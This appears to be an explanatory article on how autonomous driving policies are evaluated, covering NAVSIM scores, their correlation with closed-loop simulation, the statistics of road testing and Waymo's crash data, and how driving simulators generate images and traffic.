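Most recorded driving is so easy that it doesn't separate good policies from bad ones. On unfiltered recordings, a car that holds its speed and heading gets a PDM Score of 79, against 91 for the human. *NAVSIM* therefore removes the scenes where this rule scores above 80, along with those where the human scores below 80, which often contain labelling errors. On the roughly 12,000 remaining test scenes, the rule scores about 21 and the human 94.8. A network given only the car's motion and a navigation command scores 65.6, while policies with cameras score 83 to 84. On nuScenes, a similar network had matched or beaten the camera-based planners.

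The best policies now score higher than the human. *DriveZero* (2026) reports the first end-to-end policy to do so, and *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports a score of 95.5. This is weaker evidence of safe driving than it sounds, because the filter removed every scene in which the human collided, left the road or had a time-to-collision failure. Any of these pulls a scene's score below 60. The human's subscores for all three are therefore 100, and nearly all of the points the human loses are for progress, where the subscore is 87.5. The larger version of DriveZero gets 92.5 for progress and a little over 99 for collisions and drivable area, so it beats the human by covering more ground in four seconds.

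Some policies also train on the benchmark's score. *SIMSCALE* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes planners that choose from a fixed set of paths and learn to predict the score for each one. This is a reasonable way to teach a network about collisions, but the network also learns the score's flaws, such as ignoring cars approaching from behind.

### Eight policies on two benchmarks

*NAVSIM* compared the PDM Score with closed-loop results for 151 planners in the nuPlan simulator. For every type of planner, the PDM Score tracked those results better than nuPlan's older open-loop score, which measures displacement and heading errors. Some of that agreement is expected because the PDM Score is adapted from nuPlan's closed-loop score.

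*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* offers a more independent check. It collects published results for eight methods scored on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. In Bench2Drive, the policy drives and other traffic reacts.

| Method | PDM Score | Collision subscore | Progress subscore | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
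| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The two rankings are close, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.90. Progress alone gives 0.83, and the collision subscore only 0.45. Seven of the eight methods have collision subscores within one point of each other, which leaves little to rank them by, so the low correlation does not mean that collisions are unimportant.

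Displacement error is a far worse predictor of driving score. For seven methods with published L2 errors, the paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving. Recalculating it from the paper's own table gives −0.14. Even that weak correlation depends on one policy, TCP, which has both the largest error and the lowest driving score. Among the other six, the correlation is +0.37, so policies with larger errors tended to drive better.

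SafeDrive is an exception to the pattern for the PDM Score. It ranks third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, behind Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which it beat by two to three points on NAVSIM. The paper attributes this to excessive caution, noting that SafeDrive has the best safety subscores of the eight methods and that Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving. This explanation does not fit the numbers well, because SafeDrive's progress subscore is higher than those of the two methods that overtook it. The driving scores in this comparison also come from a version of the Bench2Drive rules that, according to the paper, reports slow driving separately. The reason for the reversal remains unclear, though chance may have contributed, since repeated runs of one model differ by about 5 points and SafeDrive trails Hydra-NeXt by 7.

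With only eight methods, the correlation is uncertain. The usual approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.55 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.90. The interval for progress is about 0.3 to 0.97, so the data do not establish which score is the better predictor. The result also depends a good deal on the weak policies at the bottom of the table. The rank correlation is 0.60 among the five policies with the highest PDM Scores, which are the ones a developer would be choosing between. CARLA is also a simulator, with artificial images and scripted hazards, so even a perfect correlation would not show that NAVSIM predicts driving on a road.

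### Turns that go wrong

Every NAVSIM scene begins in a position that a human driver reached, so the scores don't show how a policy drives from positions it reached itself. *LaWanle* measures this by testing policies on ordinary turns at junctions. Four leading policies succeed in 86 to 95 per cent of turns when judged by their NAVSIM plans. The table shows how often they completed turns when they had to drive them in three simulators built from real recordings.

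| Policy | PDM Score | AlpaSim turns passed | Odyssey turns passed | HUGSIM turns passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |

A replay of the human's drive passed 88 to 100 per cent of the tests. Only about a tenth of the policies' failures were at-fault collisions with other vehicles. In most failures, the car left the road, stalled or missed the turn.

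The experiments suggest that the policies fail turns because they don't correct small errors in heading. When the researchers turned the car by four degrees as it entered the junction, in whichever direction that policy handled worse, three policies failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by five centimetres had almost no effect. The researchers also took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than two degrees. The policies then passed 36 of them. A NAVSIM plan with the same small error would probably have scored well, because the four seconds end before the error has grown.

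Results also differ between simulators. WA-JEPA passed 68 per cent of turns in HUGSIM but 9 per cent in AlpaSim. Policies generally did best in the simulator their developers had used. An offline score that perfectly predicted results in one simulator would predict results in the others poorly.

### Scoring the recovery from a small deviation

The second version of NAVSIM tries to test recovery without running a full simulation. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) do this by preparing views from slightly wrong positions before testing any policy.

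For each scene, they take the place the human had reached after four seconds and choose points around it, up to two metres to either side and at five-metre intervals along the road. They reconstruct the scene in three dimensions from the recorded images and render what the cameras would have shown at each point. On average there are 12 such views per scene. The test then has two stages:

1. The policy plans from the real images. The scorer projects the plan four seconds ahead, gives it a score $s_1$ and notes where the car ends up, $\hat{x}$.
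2. The policy plans again from each prepared view, starting at point $x^i$, and each new plan gets its own score $s_2^i$.

The final score gives more weight to the views nearest to where the first plan would have taken the car:

$$s = s_1 \times \frac{\sum_i w^i s_2^i}{\sum_i w^i}, \qquad w^i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With the standard setting of $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and distances in metres, a view half a metre from the car's end point gets 29 per cent of the weight of a view exactly at that point. A view a metre away gets less than 1 per cent. So a policy that drifts half a metre to the left is scored mainly on whether it can recover from about that position.

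Each stage uses an extended PDM Score, which adds checks for things like traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. A violation doesn't count if the human driver committed the same one. Other vehicles are now rule-based agents that react to traffic instead of replaying their recorded motion.

Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a linear correlation of 0.89 with the results of eight-second closed-loop runs in nuPlan, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage score. The two-stage score therefore accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop results between planners, and the single-stage score for about 70 per cent. The two-stage score needs an average of 13 plans per scene, versus 80 for a closed-loop run. But the planners received the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images, so the rendered views were not tested.

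Cao and colleagues separately tested how rendered images affect the score, using a camera-based policy trained only on real images. Replacing the real images with rendered ones from the same position lowered its score from 62.3 to 61.0. Moving the policy to the displaced positions lowered the score to 44.2. Most of the loss therefore came from being in an unfamiliar position, which is the effect the test is meant to measure.

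The method still covers only one deviation and one attempt to recover. The positions are fixed in advance, and the heading and speed at each come from similar human drives. If a policy arrives a few metres short of the nearest position and three degrees off course, the test restarts it at that position with a slightly different heading. Cao and colleagues also say that they have not shown a correlation with results from real vehicles.

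*Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test of how well the two-stage score predicts driving in HUGSIM. The team trained three policies, then retrained each with guidance from a large pretrained vision model. They scored all six versions on navhard, the official two-stage test, and also let them drive in HUGSIM.

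| Policy | navhard, original | navhard, retrained | HUGSIM, original | HUGSIM, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 27.6 | 31.7 | 22.1 | 24.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 30.5 | 35.8 | 22.2 | 28.6 |
| RAP (modified) | 32.8 | 49.2 | 7.3 | 10.3 |

Within each row, a higher offline score goes with better closed-loop driving, but this doesn't hold between rows. RAP has the best navhard score and by far the worst HUGSIM score, both before and after retraining. Waymo's scaling results had the same limitation. However, HUGSIM is an unusual test. It inserts scripted vehicles, some of which steer into the tested car, and *LaWanle* reports that even the recorded human drive scores only 0.15 out of 1 when they are present.

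### Weighting errors by the model's uncertainty

NAVSIM needs a detailed map and the labelled position of every nearby vehicle. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) looks for a score that needs only recordings and the policy.

They first ran the same kind of study as Codevilla and colleagues had in 2018, but under harder conditions. Their 82 models controlled the throttle and brake as well as the steering, on CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. The older offline scores predicted driving less well than before. The steering-direction score's correlation with completed trips had reached 0.65 in 2018, but its correlation with the driving score in the new study was only 0.22.

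Aich and colleagues suspected that ordinary errors are dominated by easy moments, and that crashes happen at moments when the model is unsure. To measure this, they ran the model several times on the same input, randomly switching off parts of the network each time. The variance of its outputs, $u_i$, is large when the answer depends on which parts are working. They then weighted the error at each moment by that variance:

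$$\text{UWE} = \sum_t \beta_t\, \mathbb{E}\left[u_i^{\gamma}\, L_t(a_i, \hat{a}_i)\right].$$

Here $L_t$ is an ordinary error, such as the squared difference between the human's action $a_i$ and the policy's $\hat{a}_i$. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly uncertainty counts, and $\beta_t$ sets how much each type of error contributes.

This uncertainty-weighted error (UWE) had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, 0.08 above the best earlier measure, which the paper's abstract reports as an improvement of "over 13%". A correlation of 0.69 still leaves about half of the variation between models unexplained. If the $\beta_t$ were tuned on the same 82 models, the correlation for new models would be somewhat lower. Estimating uncertainty from several separately trained networks instead raised the correlation to 0.80. Taking the weights from one fixed model for all 82 policies worked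 about as well as computing them for each policy, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.73. The weights may therefore reflect which scenes are difficult for any policy more than each policy's particular weaknesses.

In the same tests, the PDM Score predicted driving less well than UWE. This does not contradict the 0.90 correlation from the eight published methods, because a correlation depends on which policies are compared. Aich and colleagues compared variants of a single design, some deliberately impaired, while the eight methods differ in design and come from different teams.

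They also tested small real vehicles. A wheeled robot drove short indoor routes with traffic lights and moving toys in its way, and a radio-controlled truck drove longer routes through a pedestrian plaza. Indoors, the uncertainty-weighted error had the strongest correlation with all five measures of driving. In the plaza, it best predicted whether the truck completed its route, but the unweighted error better predicted the overall driving score. This is rare evidence from outside a simulator, but neither vehicle drove among other cars or fast enough for a mistake to endanger a passenger.

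### Screening candidates

The main advantage of these scores is how little computation they need. NAVSIM requires one plan per scene, while a 15-second closed-loop run at ten plans a second requires 150 plans and new sensor data for each. A developer with many candidates can score them all offline and simulate only those that score highest. Simulating only the four of the eight methods above with the highest PDM Scores would have halved the work and still found the three best drivers. But keeping only the top scorer of Zhang and colleagues' three policies would have kept the worst driver. The score is safer for rejecting clearly bad candidates than for choosing the best one, particularly when the designs differ.

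Small differences in score deserve little trust. *NAVSIM* reports scores of 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4 for three copies of TransFuser that differ only in their random starting point. That 1.1-point spread is much larger than the 0.2-point gap between the two highest published scores, 95.5 and 95.3.

The four-second limit also hides improvements that matter over longer drives. *DriveMind* (2026) describes a policy that tracks several ways the traffic could develop and updates their likelihood as it drives. This feature raised its NAVSIM score by only 2.8 points, to 81.0, but raised its Bench2Drive results substantially more, because there the traffic had time to develop. The limit can hide small faults too. A car that is slightly slow loses a point or two of progress in four seconds, but on a real route it may miss a green light or leave a gap that another driver moves into.

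A developer also cannot convert the collision subscore into a crash rate. The 12,146 test scenes add up to about 13.5 hours of driving. A policy that crashed once in every 1,000 hours of ordinary driving, which would be far too often for public use, would have only about a 1 per cent chance of crashing in a random sample of that length. The test scenes are not a random sample, because they were filtered for difficulty. A collision in one of them means only that the plan would have hit something if the car had followed it without correction for four seconds and nobody else had reacted.

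## Why not test every new version on the road?

A road test avoids most of the problems described so far. The policy drives a real car, the camera images are real, and other drivers react to what the car does, so the developer can count crashes instead of estimating how those drivers would have responded. But serious crashes are so rare per mile that a useful count takes far more driving than a developer can do between one version and the next. The driving also puts people at risk who never agreed to take part in the test.

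### The arithmetic of rare events

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse. The simplest case is a test in which nobody dies. If the true death rate per mile is $F$, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is

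$$(1-F)^n \approx e^{-nF}.$$

For 95 per cent confidence, the test must be long enough that a car as dangerous as the average human driver would get through it without a death only 5 per cent of the time. That happens when $nF = \ln 20$, which is about 3, so

$$n \approx \frac{3}{F} = \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover this distance.

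Even a very good car could fail this test. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe as a human has a 74 per cent chance. A single death raises the distance needed for the same claim to about 435 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) analyses this case with Bayesian methods, which also use what the developer knew before the test. It finds that the more death-free miles a car has driven before a death, the more it usually needs afterwards to restore the earlier level of confidence.

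Showing that a car is better than a human takes much longer. Suppose its true death rate $\lambda$ is 20 per cent below the human rate $\lambda_H$, and the developer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at 95 per cent confidence. Kalra and Paddock's formula gives

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_H - \lambda}\right)^2 \approx 11 \text{ billion miles}.$$

If the car were only 5 per cent better, the distance would be 215 billion miles. The table shows the results for deaths and for more common events, with the time a 100-car fleet would need.

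| What the test must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The car's own rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| 20 per cent better than humans | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

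All these figures treat the human rate as exactly known, but it changes over time (it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994), and many injuries and crashes are missing from official statistics. Kalra and Paddock note that allowing for this uncertainty would increase the required distances.

Newer death rates hardly change the distances needed. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, published that November. At that rate, the death-free test takes 294 million miles, and showing a 20 per cent improvement takes about 12 billion. The rate for a full year can be higher than for its first half. The estimate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, but NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces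 Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* puts the full year at 1.10, at which the death-free test takes 272 million miles.

Fleets have changed much more. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars could finish the death-free test in six weeks. But putting 10,000 untried cars on public roads would amount to deploying them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo reported a total of 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At that pace of roughly 100 million miles in six months, the whole fleet would need about a year and a half to complete the 294-million-mile test for one version of its software.

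### Why earlier miles count for less

Developers have to start road testing again with each version unless the miles driven by earlier versions still count as evidence. *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a way of building cars whose safety can be checked, argues that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence. That is too strict for a trivial change, but retraining a neural network alters its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, and may fix one manoeuvre while making another worse.

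Waymo's published statistics combine all its software releases. The company argues that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that road safety researchers routinely group different manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Combining releases is a reasonable way to find out whether Waymo's service as a whole has reduced crashes, but a poor way to find out whether the latest release is safe. Waymo's cars have been in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for its human benchmark, a reduction of 82 per cent. If a new release had doubled Waymo's rate over the last 20 million miles, the overall reduction would still be 81 per cent.

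Evidence from driving in one city is also less informative about a new one. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. None of Waymo's cities in the comparison gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, where the company still has too few miles. An insurer might give experience from elsewhere partial weight, which actuaries call credibility weighting. But choosing the weight requires knowing how similar the old and new conditions are for this particular car, and only driving in the new conditions would show that.

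Developers usually want to know whether version B is better than version A, and this takes even more driving than a comparison with a fixed human rate, because chance affects both counts. With the same confidence and chance of detection as before, each version must drive

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,(\lambda_A + \lambda_B)}{(\lambda_A - \lambda_B)^2}$$

miles. If A matches the human death rate of 1.09 and B is 20 per cent better, that is about 25 billion miles each. Using injury crashes instead makes the numbers smaller but still impractical. If A has Waymo's current rate of 0.67 per million miles and B is 20 per cent better, each must drive about 415 million miles, more than Waymo has driven in its history. The safer the cars become, the longer such comparisons take.

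Large differences take fewer miles to detect. If B were twice as likely as A to be in an injury crash, driving each version 28 million miles would probably be enough to detect it. But by then B would have been in about 19 more injury crashes than A.

Developers can limit this harm by releasing a version to a few cars first. This would catch a version that crashes constantly, but could easily miss one with moderate faults. A million miles without an injury crash rules out only rates above about 3 per million miles, and a version just under that limit would have injury crashes at more than four times Waymo's current average rate.

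### Who bears the risk

Road tests endanger pedestrians, who, unlike the passengers in a test car, haven't chosen to take part. To reduce the danger, developers put a trained supervisor behind the wheel. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and the supervisor was looking away from the road. People's attention tends to drift when they watch a machine that nearly always drives well, so a supervisor reduces the risk to bystanders but doesn't remove it.

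Supervision also changes what a road test measures. When the supervisor takes over, nobody sees what the policy would have done next. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers review such incidents to work out whether the car would have crashed. This is the same kind of counterfactual question that makes logs hard to use, and it arises at the moments that matter most. The distance between takeovers, which California publishes for many companies, depends partly on how quickly each company's supervisors take over.

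If a driverless car really is safer than human drivers, every month of delay means more deaths. Human drivers also put bystanders at risk without asking them, and an estimated 16,750 people died on US roads in the first half of 2026. Kalra and Paddock count failing to recognise a safer car as an error in its own right, and Kalra warned that overly strict standards might prevent wide deployment. These are good reasons to deploy a car that other evidence already shows to be better than human drivers, but they don't justify testing an unproven version in traffic, because nobody yet knows whether it would save lives.

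Even a developer willing to accept the risk could not arrange the most informative tests. In the lorry example, the developer needs to know what happens when the driver in the overtaking lane looks up too late. Testing that on a public road would mean waiting for an inattentive driver or deliberately endangering one. A closed track with dummies can reproduce some hazards, but only those someone has thought of, and without ordinary drivers making their own decisions. Few test plans would have included what happened in 2023, when a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just thrown into its path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a less extreme event, a vehicle suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway, as very difficult to test in the real world.

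Developers also can't repeat a road event exactly. Suppose version A pulls out from behind the lorry and the car behind has to brake hard. The developer changes the policy, and the next day version B pulls out on the same road without trouble. Version B may be better, or the gap may have been 40 metres instead of 30, or the driver behind may have been more alert. Such differences average out only over the distances calculated above.

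### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo has now driven far enough to show clear results for injuries. The table compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles with the number its benchmark predicts for human drivers over the same distance on the same kinds of roads. The counts are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes and treat the human rate as exact.

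| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The last row may change, because Waymo counts a crash there only after it obtains a police report confirming how serious the injury was. Intervals for individual types of crash are wider. For example, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found 91 per cent fewer airbag crashes with other vehicles at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 76 to 98 per cent.

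The human benchmark is a larger source of doubt than chance. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report even trivial contacts involving driverless cars, so the researchers read each incident description and judged whether an ordinary driver would have told the police. They counted 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. By that count, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent, and its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower.

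The overall injury figures agree closely, but the benchmarks used to calculate them can differ widely. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate of 6.71. Waymo raises its figure by about half to allow for crashes that people never report. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while the IIHS researchers used the whole urban area. Both choices are defensible. Even if human drivers had only half as many injury crashes overall as Waymo estimates, the injury crash rate of Waymo's cars would still be 64 per cent lower than theirs.

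Some of the fall in injuries comes from empty cars rather than safer driving. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not its cars are occupied, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as crashes that cause injuries.

None of this shows whether Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but that calculation assumed no deaths, a single unchanging system and the national mix of roads. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million Waymo miles they studied, but human drivers in the same areas would have been in only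 about 1.1 over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes.

The injury results can't simply be extrapolated to deaths either. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in its human benchmark. Because the mix of crashes is so different, the ratio of deaths to injuries for human drivers may not apply to Waymo. The 95 per cent reduction in the most serious crashes is encouraging but rests on only three Waymo crashes. To study deaths more directly, Waymo used simulation to reconstruct fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

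Very few developers could collect road evidence on this scale. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. A university group or a new company with a promising policy has no fleet to test it on. The results also describe releases that were already carrying passengers. Waymo uses a range of other tests to approve each new release before any of these statistics exist for it. Alongside its millions of road miles a week, it drives tens of billions of miles in simulation.

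## What does a simulator compute, and why does that help?

A driving simulator computes, a fraction of a second at a time, what would happen if a given policy drove through a given scene. The policy makes its own decisions, as it would in a road test, but a model supplies everything else, including the camera images, the motion of the car and the behaviour of other drivers. The simulator provides another way to estimate a policy's value without putting it in traffic, though the accuracy of the model limits the accuracy of the estimate.

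### A tenth of a second in the lorry scene

Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023), in *Waymax*, write the simulation loop in four lines of code, and most driving simulators run some version of it. In the lorry scene, the steps are:

1. Load the scenario. The simulator reads the first second of a recording and places the lorry, the tested car and the faster car at their recorded positions and speeds.
2. Produce the policy's input, which is either a set of camera images from the tested car's current position or a list of nearby objects.
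3. Run the policy. If it outputs a planned path, a controller converts the path into steering and acceleration.
4. Move the tested car a tenth of a second forward, using a model of how a vehicle responds to its controls.
5. Move the lorry, the faster car and everyone else.
6. Score the new positions for collisions, road departures and progress.
7. Return to step 2, until the run ends.

A common choice for step 4 is the kinematic bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *HUGSIM*, use this version:

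$$\dot x = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v\tan\delta}{L}, \qquad \dot v = a.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ give the car's position, $\theta$ its heading and $v$ its speed. The policy or its controller sets the steering angle $\delta$ and the acceleration $a$, and $L$ is the distance between the axles. Suppose $L$ is 2.8 metres and the candidate turns the front wheels half a degree at 25 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, the car has moved 2.5 metres and turned 0.45 degrees. The equations have no term for grip, so the simulated car corners the same way on ice and on dry tarmac.

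For step 6, simulators usually count a collision when two vehicles' outlines overlap as seen from above. Zhou and colleagues then compute a score much like NAVSIM's at every moment of the run, average it, and multiply the average by the share of the route completed. A faultless run that covers half the route scores 0.5.

### Where the policy's input comes from

| Source of input | Examples | What each new scene needs | Main weakness |
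|---|---|---|---|
| Game engine | CARLA | Hand-built streets and vehicles | Artificial-looking images |
| Reconstruction | AlpaSim, HUGSIM | A recording of the place | Views far from the recorded path |
| Generative world model | Waymo World Model, OmniDreams | A starting image, a layout or a written description | Heavy computation, and details the model makes up |
| Object positions only | Waymax, nuPlan | A log of where everything was | No test of how the policy reads images |

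CARLA is free, open-source software that draws its streets with a game engine. Designers model the roads, buildings and vehicles in three dimensions, and the engine can draw them from any position, so the tested car can go anywhere. The modelling takes a lot of labour. To copy 15 real junctions into CARLA, *DriveE2E* corrected road layouts against satellite and street-level photographs, placed traffic lights by hand and aligned everything in a 3D editor.

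Reconstruction starts from recorded images instead. HUGSIM uses a method called 3D Gaussian splatting, in which a program represents a street as a huge number of soft coloured blobs, each with its own position, shape and transparency. The program adjusts the blobs until pictures drawn from the recorded camera positions match the recording. It can then draw the view from positions where there was no camera. Blobs at the wrong depth may look correct from the recorded lane but badly distorted from the next one. HUGSIM reduces this problem by forcing the ground into nearly flat patches, which keeps lane markings straight. It also inserts vehicles reconstructed from photographs taken from all sides, because a car recorded only from behind has no usable front.

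AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, generates camera images separately from scoring the driving. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), the simulator renders the view from virtual cameras at the tested car's current position at every step, and uses a separate ground surface and map to determine whether the car has left the road. An error in an image can therefore make the policy drive badly without making the score wrong.

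In a small experiment, *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two sources of images with a real street in Munich. On the real street, a neural network steered a car along 450 metres of residential road and completed all three runs. In a CARLA copy of the street, with the engine's own images, it failed all three after about a fifth of the distance. With reconstructed images it completed all three, although the car was outside its driving corridor at two-thirds of the measured points.

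A generative world model produces each new image based on what it learned in training. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one such model, OmniDreams, which was trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. The model's inputs are a starting image, a written description of the conditions, its own earlier images, and a diagram of where the lanes and vehicles should be. When generating four camera views, it makes 16 frames at a time, a little over half a second of video. The policy and the other traffic cannot change their movements during that time, in which a car at 25 metres per second travels 13 metres. Generating the four views in real time requires 30 frames a second. One high-end graphics processor produces only 12, and four produce 48.

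NVIDIA tested four policies in AlpaSim on 501 scenes, first with reconstructed images and then with images generated by OmniDreams, and left everything else unchanged. The policies ranked in the same order by total incidents both times. This does not fully support NVIDIA's conclusion that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world, because the comparison was with another simulator and three of the four policies were one network with four, two or one cameras, whose order is easy to guess. AlpaSim also counted incidents only while the car was within four metres of its recorded path, so it would not have counted a crash two lanes away. Close to that path, the reconstructed and generated images were about equally realistic. Further away, the reconstructed images deteriorated quickly and the generated ones much less, as measured by a standard test of how closely sets of videos resemble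 each other.

Waymo announced its own version, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It adapts Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and generates lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can control it by changing the car's driving actions or the layout of the road and its users, or by describing what they want in words, such as snow. They can take a real drive in which the car gave way and simulate what would have happened if it had gone ahead. Because Genie 3 learned from a vast range of videos, the model can also generate scenes the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo provides example videos but no measurements of the generated scenes' accuracy.

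Waymax and nuPlan give the policy the positions of the objects around it instead of images, which makes them very fast. Fu and colleagues can replay about 44,000 eight-second scenes, or 98 hours of driving, in less than two minutes on one machine with eight graphics processors. A policy that would have failed to see the lorry passes such a test easily, because the simulator gives it the lorry's position.

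### Who moves the other cars

Log replay is still the simplest way to move other traffic. DriveE2E uses it partly because making every road user reactive would slow down large evaluations, and partly because current reactive models, according to the paper, are unstable at busy junctions.

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, describe the opposite faults of the two older methods. Replayed drivers seem far too aggressive because they never give way, and rule-based drivers are too accommodating. The Intelligent Driver Model illustrates the second fault. It sets a vehicle's acceleration to

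$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}},$$

where $v_0$ is the speed the driver would like, $s$ is the gap ahead, $\Delta v$ is the speed at which the gap is closing, and $s^*$ is the gap the driver wants. The other letters are settings: a minimum gap $s_0$, a time gap $T$, and a comfortable acceleration $a$ and braking rate $b$. Suppose they are 2 metres, 1.5 seconds, and 1 and 2 metres per second squared. When the candidate pulls out 30 metres ahead of the car in the overtaking lane, the simulated driver of that car, already at the desired 30 metres per second, wants a gap of 100 metres. The rule tells the driver to brake immediately at 11 metres per second squared, which is more than most cars can manage. Slowing at 0.4 would have been enough to avoid a collision.

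The choice of traffic changes the results a great deal. Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies in Waymax against each kind of traffic, then tested both sets of policies against both kinds. These are the shares of runs with a collision:

| Traffic during training | Tested against replayed traffic | Tested against rule-based traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 8.7% | 4.9% |
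| Rule-based | 25.2% | 6.5% |

A developer who tested only against rule-based traffic would think the two sets of policies were almost equally good. Fu and colleagues suspect that the policies in the second row learned to rely on other cars stopping for them. The left-hand column isn't the true collision rate either, because real drivers would have avoided some of those collisions.

Waymo firmly favours simulation with reactive traffic, which it calls closed-loop simulation. Its August 2026 list of lessons compares replay to stepping into a video, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not respond to the car. In closed-loop simulation, other vehicles respond when the car swerves or brakes, which Waymo says gives the most realistic assessment. Waymo says this lets engineers study complex interactions and find rare problems before the cars meet them on the road. It also makes reinforcement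 learning possible, since a policy can learn from the effects of its actions. The argument fits the lorry scene, where replay produces a collision that an attentive driver would have prevented. However, Waymo gives no figures for how much the results differ, and its argument depends on simulated drivers reacting as real ones would.

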